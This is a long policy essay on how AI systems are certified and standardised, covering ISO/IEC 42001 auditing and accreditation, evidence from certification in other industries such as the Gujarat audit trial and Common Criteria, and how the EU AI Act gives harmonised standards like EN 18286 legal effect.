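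ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. They need education or training equivalent to a university degree, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant audit training. They must also have taken part in at least three management system audits, or spent ten days on them, in the past five years. Auditors who meet these requirements should be able to follow a risk through a company's records. A year of AI work may not be enough to judge whether a developer's safety tests are any good, although the audit team can share technical knowledge and bring in experts.

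Experienced auditors are harder to find in a new field. Team leaders are supposed to have learned under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, the standard also accepts experience with ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security management.

The impartiality rules mostly keep auditing separate from consulting. According to NABCB's checklist, a certification body may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under names such as inspections or assessments, or outsource the certification audit. These rules stop auditors from auditing their own work, but the client still chooses and pays the certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 addresses that financial pressure only indirectly, by requiring the certification body to examine its sources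 of income and show that they don't compromise its judgement.

A national accreditation body checks whether a certification body follows these rules. It reviews the written procedures, and its staff can watch auditors work at a client's premises. *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from ANAB, the main US accreditation body for this work, lists 42001 and 42006 among the requirements, along with one of ANAB's own rules.

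Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, according to IAF (2026), their former international forum. Bodies that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, under which they treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Germany can then rely on a certificate from an auditor accredited in the United States. A new organisation, Global ACI, took over this arrangement on 1 January 2026 (NATA, *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, 2026). No higher authority oversees it, so the final check is the accreditation bodies' evaluation of one another.

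### The first accreditations and the current holders

ANAB opened its programme for 42001 in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. Schellman (2024), an American audit firm, announced on 24 September 2024 that it was the first certification body ANAB had accredited for 42001. ISO and IEC did not publish 42006, the international standard for these auditors' competence in AI, until July 2025, after the first accredited auditors had begun work.

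Britain followed more than a year later. BSI (2025) announced its accreditation by UKAS, the British accreditation body, on 17 November 2025, about two months before the date CEPA gives. UKAS says it assessed BSI during and after a pilot. BSI already had Dutch accreditation and later added ANAB's, according to its own announcement. Mutual recognition should make three accreditations unnecessary, so BSI's decision to get them suggests that a familiar national accreditation body still helps to sell certificates.

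Other countries are at an early stage. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports Canada's first accreditation for 42001. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certification bodies by September 2026.

A certificate can also become accredited after it is issued. A-LIGN, another American audit firm, certified the video company Synthesia before ANAB had accredited A-LIGN for 42001. After it was accredited, A-LIGN announced that its clients, including Synthesia, now had accredited certificates.

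Amazon Web Services, one of the large companies that hold certificates, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which converts speech to text. Its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. The certificate concerns how Amazon manages these services, so customers can't use it to judge how another developer trained a model they use through Bedrock.

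CEPA reports that Google's and Microsoft's certificates likewise cover only parts of their AI operations. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or IBM should ask for the exact scope before relying on the company's certification. They can also ask the certification body, which under 17021-1 must disclose a certificate's status and scope on request, except in unusual cases such as a security risk.

ISO's annual survey of certificates first included 42001 in its 2025 edition. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates across all surveyed standards at the end of 2025. About 2.95 million of them are for three long-established standards, which cover quality, environmental management and workplace safety. The remaining certificates, roughly 330,000, are spread across all the other standards, so 42001 can have only a fraction of them. ISO/IEC 27001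 alone had 96,709 certificates a year earlier, according to Global STD's *Infografia ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

The survey leaves out certificates from unaccredited auditors and may miss some from accredited ones. The 2024 edition drew on CertSearch, an international database. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, warns in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that German certification bodies need not submit their data and that doing so may be unlawful.

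### Does the certificate say anything about the model?

Critics object that an auditor can certify a developer without testing its model. The audit rules support this objection, since they call for interviews, observation and a review of records but don't require the auditor to query the model. Even CEPA, which calls 42001 the first global trust mark for AI, accepts that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude.

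Suppose the vendor's own tests show that attackers obtain an improper refund in 3 of every 100 attempts. If the vendor has decided that up to 5 is acceptable and has recorded its reasons, the auditors can find that it conforms. A competitor with a limit of 1 would have to improve its agent after the same result. Both vendors could receive the same certificate, and the bank could not use it to tell which one had the stricter limit.

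The audit does consider results, however. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors must determine whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the system that failed. If the vendor had promised to stay below 1 in 100 and its records showed 3 in 100, the auditors should notice. But they would be relying on the vendor's own target and data, and would not have tried to obtain a refund themselves.

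Defenders of management certification reply that a test is of little use without sound management. A laboratory may attack the agent in March, but by June the vendor may have changed the model, the instructions and the tools. The March result helps the bank only if the vendor knows which version the laboratory tested, controls later changes, decides when to repeat the test and fixes what the testers found. ISO/IEC 42001 requires processes for this kind of work, and a vendor that lacks them can't tell whether a test result still applies.

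The reply is right about management, but it supports only a modest claim for the certificate. A vendor can keep good records without a certificate, and 13 days of sampling give only moderate assurance that a certified vendor keeps them. Whether certified firms perform better is an empirical question, which researchers have studied for older standards such as ISO 9001. The bank can treat the certificate as a sign that certain documents exist and ask to see them. It would learn far more about the agent from the statement of applicability and the latest test results, with the limits the vendor chose, than from the certificate.

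### Why certifying the agent itself is harder

A body certifying the agent would work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which covers the certification of products, processes and services. It would have to declare that the agent meets stated requirements, which requires a property to measure, a limit, and a method that gives the same result in another laboratory. A standard for electric kettles, for example, can state how much current may leak and how to measure it, and the factory then makes thousands of kettles to the same design.

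To make "The agent resists prompt injection" a requirement of that kind, someone would have to decide which attacks to try and how many successful ones are too many. If the list of attacks is public, developers can train their models to withstand those attacks and little else, but if it is secret, the vendor can't easily challenge a bad result. The agent may also answer the same message differently on two occasions. After an update, the certification body has to decide whether the agent is still the same product.

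Few AI standards settle these points. NTIA observed that standards bodies often avoid setting a level of acceptable risk, and SC 42 expects some of its standards on testing machine learning to take years. Even EN 18286, the first European standard written for the AI Act, concerns how a provider organises its quality controls.

Narrow products are easier to certify than general ones. A scheme could limit the share of words that a speech-to-text service gets wrong on a fixed set of recordings, although the result would be weak evidence of how the service handles accents missing from the set. A general customer-service agent is harder to certify because it can receive almost any message, and much of the harm it can do depends on the tools and limits that each customer gives it.

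ISO (2025) explains in its introduction to 42006 that a product certification scheme may use an existing 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate checks. The product certifier could then accept the earlier audit of the vendor's management and spend its own time on the agent. It would still need a limit on improper refunds per thousand attempts and a description of how testers should try to obtain them.

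## What certification achieved in other industries

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether certified vendors manage AI better than uncertified ones. Researchers have checked the records of some older certifications against government data on pollution, accidents and company survival. Companies usually choose whether to seek certification, so in most of these studies, if certified companies do better, it is hard to know whether certification improved them or better companies were more likely to apply.

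### ISO 9001 and company growth

ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, has much the same requirements as 42001, including written policies, internal audits and regular visits by an outside certification body. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. It estimated how likely each company was to adopt the standard, given its characteristics, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters.

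Levine and Toffel found that companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than those that didn't. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers have data on. An owner who plans to expand may get a certificate because new customers ask for one, and the company might have grown without it. Even if the certificate caused the growth, it may have done so by bringing in customers rather than improving the product. Similarly, if banks start to refuse AI vendors without a 42001 certificate, certified vendors will grow faster whether or not their agents make fewer mistakes.

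### ISO 14001 and air pollution rules

Researchers studying ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, have a better measure of conduct because US regulators record which plants break air pollution rules. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) used these records to measure the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each of 3,709 large plants as out of compliance. Of these plants, 151 held ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001.

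Because plants chose whether to join, the study first modelled which ones would, using information such as past violations, inspections, emissions and size. It then estimated the effect of joining on compliance, allowing for unrecorded factors that might influence both. Certification reduced the time a plant spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

That estimate depends heavily on the model. Certified plants spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance on average and uncertified plants 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. The rest of the 25 days comes from adjusting for differences between the two groups. Potoski and Prakash got similar results from several other models, but they warn that other voluntary programmes the plants had joined may explain some of the effect. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, also concludes that ISO 14001 members on average pollute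 less and comply better with the law.

Plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. Those that always complied had little to gain, and those that never complied may have found the cost too high. The estimated benefit was also smaller among plants with perfect past records, which suggests that certification helps most where there are problems to fix. Potoski and Prakash think that a management system catches violations caused by ignorance and that outside audits discourage deliberate ones, but they did not test either explanation directly.

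They also list reasons to expect some companies to adopt the standard only symbolically, writing the documents and passing the audit but working as before. Companies with poor records can join ISO 14001 and do not have to show better compliance, and there is no evident way to punish members that fall short. Many certified plants could have made no change at all even though the average improvement was 25 days.

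ISO 42001 has the same weakness, since a vendor can pass with targets it chose itself. It also lacks an advantage that ISO 14001 had in this study. American plants already had to obey detailed air pollution rules, and inspectors checked whether they did, so a better management system could help them meet specific legal duties. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work as well where the law is weaker. AI vendors have fewer such duties for a management system to help them meet.

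### Why ISO/IEC 27001 is harder to judge

The information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, resembles 42001 more closely than the environmental standard does, but the evidence about it is weaker. Much of the research is about profits and share prices, which don't show whether certified companies are harder to break into.

Security breaches are difficult to count because companies may not notice them, or may not disclose them where the law allows. Good security management should also help a company detect intrusions, so a certified company could report more breaches than a careless competitor while suffering fewer. A researcher comparing reported breaches might then conclude that certification had made security worse.

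AI has the same problem. Agarwal and Nene found no agreed procedure for reporting AI incidents, and a bank that discovers its AI system has issued improper refunds may tell only its vendor. Until companies report failures consistently, a study of ISO/IEC 42001 like the one on air pollution will hardly be possible.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to improve its conduct without outside auditors. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion of the whole industry fell. Its main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

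In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) explain that the codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the industry's trade association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members but had not expelled any for breaking the codes.

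King and Lenox followed 3,606 US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the data on toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, as were large companies and those with well-known names.

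Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did not clean up faster than other chemical companies. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, although the difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that it would probably have made anyway.

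Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this analysis could not properly separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined. To address this, they looked at each company's other plants. If a company joins because its New Jersey plant faces local pressure, for example, its Louisiana plant enters the programme for reasons that have little to do with Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution per unit of plant size that they could attribute to the programme. In some versions of their analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9% higher than it would have been outside the programme, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

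King and Lenox suspected that the program lacked a well-informed outsider who could impose penalties, and they named independent certifiers as one candidate. The association later made certification compulsory, which allowed researchers to test part of this idea. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares members and non-members among 821 plants before and after the requirement took effect in 2005, and finds that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants either.

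These two results matter more for AI than the original failure does, because a 42001 certificate already involves an outside auditor. Responsible Care's record suggests that adding an auditor achieves little if the code lets each company choose its own targets, as 42001 does.

The American nuclear industry's own programme had a stronger penalty. King and Lenox report that the industry's association twice gave the government regulator its assessment of an operator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A certification body can withdraw an AI vendor's certificate, but the vendor can still sell its agent to anyone who doesn't ask for a certificate.

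### Who pays the auditor: the trial in Gujarat

The best evidence about auditors themselves comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the more polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own private auditor. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report the readings.

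The system had safeguards that closely resemble those for AI auditors. Audit teams needed suitable degrees and a new licence every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But regulators, factories and auditors all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

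In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
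| Who pays | The factory, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of them on unannounced visits |
| What accuracy earns | Nothing extra | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the usual rules. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' own readings from the same factories, usually taken within a few weeks.

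Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke. In repeat readings, 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. Because the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

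The reformed plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a factory's electricity, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit. Factories far over the limit therefore risked the most from an honest report. Without those penalties, better auditing might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution.

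Because the trial tested the changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, so the bonuses probably helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. With higher fees alone, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings, and repeat measurements have less effect if a factory can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

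Gujarat kept the trial's central idea of assigning auditors at random. In 2015, the regulator introduced software that does this across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial.

AI certification still uses the arrangement that the trial replaced, in which the client chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues point out that ISO 14001 audits work the same way, and that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor. The audit times in ISO/IEC 42006 offer some protection against very cheap audits. Accreditation staff may also watch an audit, but auditors who know they are being watched have every reason to be careful, whereas the colleges in Gujarat visited after the auditor had left.

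Repeat checks also need something that two people can measure independently. A second laboratory could repeat a fifth of the attacks on the bank's customer-service agent and compare the number of improper refunds, if the vendor had kept the version the first laboratory tested. An audit of the vendor's management would be much harder to repeat, because two careful auditors may interview different people, sample different records and reach different conclusions.

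Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in Gujarat because experienced AI auditors are scarce and each newly assigned auditor has to learn how a complicated company works. Duflo and colleagues expect the same difficulty in financial auditing, where they suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time. A central fund would be easier to copy. Vendors could pay their audit fees into it, and an accreditation body or regulator could choose the auditor.

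### Common Criteria: certifying a technical product

Common Criteria is the closest ISO precedent for certifying the AI product itself. Governments developed it in the 1990s to evaluate the security of information technology, and ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. Developers have used it for operating systems, firewalls and the chips in bank cards and passports.

The developer first writes a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist, the security functions that deal with them and the conditions in which customers will use it. A government or a group of buyers can write a protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements for a class of products such as firewalls. An approved laboratory then examines the product and its documents. A national certification authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

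Many certificates state an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. At level 1, the laboratory mainly tests whether the product does what its documents describe. At level 4, it also studies the design, part of the source code and the way the developer controls changes. Level 7 requires a mathematical treatment of the design. The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a product with a few modest security functions can earn a higher level than one designed to resist much stronger attacks.

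Microsoft's Windows 2000 shows how this can mislead a buyer. It received a certificate at level 4, but the requirements assumed well-managed users who were not hostile and covered only casual attempts to break in. A company that connected the system to the internet faced a very different threat. The certificate also came late. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and obtained the certificate in October 2002, a year after releasing the next version, Windows XP.

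The developer must pay for the laboratory and for engineers to write and correct the evidence it needs. Higher levels require more evidence and time. This favours large companies and products that sell for years without much change, such as card chips, which regularly reach levels above 4.

Mutual recognition spreads the cost over more customers, because governments that have signed the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. They originally accepted certificates up to assurance level 4, but since 2014 the limit has generally been level 2, unless the product follows a protection profile that the participating countries developed together. These shared profiles specify what the laboratory must test, which makes results from different countries easier to compare. The United States went further and built its national scheme around approved profiles instead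 of assurance levels.

An AI scheme could borrow the security target. A vendor would have to state which attacks its agent should resist, which tools the agent may use and how large a refund it can issue. If the test assumed a limit of €20 and the bank planned to allow €500, the bank would see the mismatch at once. A shared profile for customer-service agents could also set the attacks and the highest acceptable failure rate. Writing one would require settling the questions about acceptable risk that AI standards bodies have mostly avoided so far.

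Changes to the product are a harder problem because a Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version in a particular configuration. When developers change a certified product, they analyse how the change affects its security. If the effect is minor, the certification authority can extend the certificate to the new version. A major change requires a new evaluation, which may reuse some of the old evidence. Many customers therefore have to choose between the certified version and a newer one that fixes known flaws.

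This procedure works best when an engineer can trace a change through the code and show that it does not affect, for example, password checking. Nobody can do that reliably for a retrained language model, because training may alter its behaviour on tasks that its developer did not mean to change. Even a new sentence in the agent's instructions could change how it responds to an attack. A certifier would have little basis for calling such a change minor without rerunning the tests.

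Once a laboratory has built an automated set of attacks for testing an AI agent, it can run them against a new version in hours, whereas a Common Criteria evaluator has to read revised design documents. The agent's certificate could therefore depend on passing the tests after every update. The laboratory would still need to keep some attacks secret and add new ones.

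## How European law gives AI standards legal effect

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It states most of these duties in general terms. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Legislators left such details to European standards and gave companies that follow those standards a legal advantage.

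The bank's customer-service agent is probably not high-risk, because answering messages and paying small refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the vendor added a tool that judges whether a customer is likely to repay a loan, the vendor would become the provider of a high-risk system, because judging people's creditworthiness is on the list. It would then have duties covering its data, records, human oversight and quality management.

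### The presumption of conformity

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This is called the presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, it moves the burden of proof to the authorities. A regulator that doubts the vendor's credit tool has to show that the tool breaks the law.

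Harmonised standards remain voluntary. The vendor may use another method, but it must then persuade the regulator that its method satisfies the Act.

The presumption extends only to the duties that a standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. The presumption does not cover a duty missing from the annex, even if the standard deals with the subject at length. A regulator can also rebut the presumption with evidence.

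In 1985, EU legislators began to limit product laws to essential requirements and leave the technical details to standards bodies. This method suits questions such as how strong a toy's seams must be. The AI Act extends it to fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination, on which engineers have no special authority.

### Six steps from request to citation

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process from request to citation. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives the dates of the standard's approval and citation, and Longterm Wiki gives the date its public enquiry began.

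| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | May 2023, revised in June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in the committee JTC 21 | Working group on operational aspects |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Opened on 30 October 2025 |
| Approval | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment | European Commission | July to October 2026 |
| Citation | European Commission | 14 October 2026 |

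The Commission's request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, as they do at ISO. JTC 21 can also adopt an ISO/IEC text or borrow from one. Hennessy and Mügge's 2026 study, *European standardization in flux*, counted about 20 ISO/IEC AI projects that feed into JTC 21's harmonised standards.

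European Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings but do not draft standards or vote. They explain the law to the experts and try to catch problems that would later prevent citation. The Commission described this role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven officials had registered as counsellors to the committee, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act.

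At the enquiry stage, anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body. After CEN and CENELEC approve the text, the Commission checks it against the Act and its own request. For many other laws it hires consultants to do this, but for AI its own staff do it, using the consultants' checklist. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should cover the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits that last criterion badly because it is a quality management standard, which consists largely of requirements on the company, but the Commission still cited it.

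If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a cited standard falls short of the law, the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 took nearly 41 months from the first request to citation, slightly longer than ISO and IEC spent on 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system. Under Article 17, the vendor needs a strategy for complying with the Act and written procedures for design, testing and data management. It must also monitor the credit tool after sale, report serious incidents and assign responsibility to named managers and staff.

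The Commission asked for separate standards for the tool itself, covering areas such as datasets, human oversight and accuracy. Following EN 18286 therefore creates no presumption that the tool judges applicants accurately or treats them fairly.

It is legally unclear whether the presumption of conformity can cover Article 17. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for systems, whereas Article 17 places a duty on the provider. But the Commission also assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17, so it evidently thinks the presumption can extend that far.

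ISO/IEC 42001 failed that assessment. The Commission found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps an organisation manage AI responsibly | Helps a provider comply with the AI Act |
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Mainly providers of high-risk AI |
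| Risk | The effect of uncertainty, including on the organisation's own objectives | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, as in the Act |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |

Suppose the credit tool wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic minority than from others. Under 42001, the vendor may weigh the harm to those applicants against its business aims, but the AI Act requires it to start from that harm and from its legal obligations. A vendor with a 42001 certificate can reuse many of its records and internal audits, but it still has to check them against the Act.

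### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission originally wanted all the standards by April 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from JTC 21, puts the revised deadline at August 2026, the month in which most high-risk duties were due to start. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives August 2025, but that would have left the committee only two months after the revised request. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline whichever date is correct. By the briefing's last update, they had published only EN 18286 and were still developing the other harmonised standards. A year earlier, Hennessy and Mügge had counted 31 planned harmonised standards in JTC 21's programme.

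JTC 21's presentation attributes the delay to the novelty and technical difficulty of the subject, the need for consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. In a trial review by the Commission in February 2025, about a dozen officials read all the drafts and objected to how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

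CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to give its six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a final vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

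That last measure weakens the public enquiry. A consumer group might point out during the enquiry that a clause lets providers choose their own limit for bias. If enough national bodies had voted yes, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the clause unchanged, and the Commission could cite it. The committee would not address the objection until the next version, and providers would rely on the clause until then. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, so its assessment matters more when the committee postpones its answers to comments.

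The boards hoped to have the standards by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, EU legislators had decided to give companies more time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites late standards and slow preparations by national governments as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June and the governments approved it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before most duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

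| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

EN 18286 therefore gives a presumption of conformity with duties that do not yet apply. The vendor of the credit tool has until December 2027 to meet them. If the remaining standards arrive late in 2027, the vendor will have little time to change its product.

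General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It refers developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### When a provider may assess itself

Article 43 of the Act sets out who must check a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For some systems, the provider needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved under EU law.

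| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Listed biometric uses, if the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other listed biometric uses | A notified body, or a public authority for some police and migration systems |
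| AI in products with their own EU safety rules | Whoever those rules require, often a notified body |

The vendor assesses its own credit tool in a first-party check. It compares its quality management system with Article 17 and its technical documents with the requirements for the tool. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. No outsider has to examine the tool, whereas the factories in Gujarat had to have an auditor, although they chose their own. For most listed uses, European law relies on the provider's own declaration and on regulators who can investigate later.

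A provider of biometric systems has more to gain from harmonised standards, because applying them in full lets it avoid assessment by a notified body. New standards could reduce the number of outside checks on these systems. Applying EN 18286 alone is not enough to avoid that assessment, because it does not cover accuracy, data or the other requirements for the system itself.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so this exception saves work only for providers that can predict how their systems will change.

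### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 allows the Commission to write technical rules itself, called "common specifications", for example if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request for standards, miss its deadline or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. The Commission must also not expect to cite a suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its alternative is at least equivalent.

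The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, despite the missed deadlines. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, which does not create a presumption of conformity. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Writing common specifications would give the Commission more control, but its staff would have to find the technical knowledge it now gets from JTC 21. The threat of common specifications may be more useful than the specifications themselves, because it gives CEN and CENELEC a reason to finish the work before the Commission takes it over.

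### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in a January 2025 report. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%, as Euronews (2025) reported. Civil society representatives made up 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four people each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, however, cites a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the argument. Hennessy and Mügge report more than 1,000 experts in JTC 21, so the campaigners may have counted only a small part of the committee. The questionnaire's result depends on who answered and how they described themselves, and some independents may be consultants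 with corporate clients. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Numbers are also an imperfect guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund these organisations. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year and the Confederation €366,000 for all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of projects still make it hard for such organisations to take part.

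It also defends a large role for industry, because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialist knowledge and companies are the main users of the result. Both points justify involving many company engineers, but they are less convincing as reasons to let those engineers decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The people affected have at least as much to contribute to that decision.

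### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The group wanted the Commission to disclose who employs the experts, make consultants name their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within their organisations. Under their code of conduct, participants also need permission to reveal who said what in a meeting.

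Anjinho opened an inquiry that September with a letter, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She observed that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way for a company to show compliance with EU safety law. She also questioned the European Commission's (2025) statement to the campaigners in January that it was "not responsible for the content" of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced it. In the 2016 case *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

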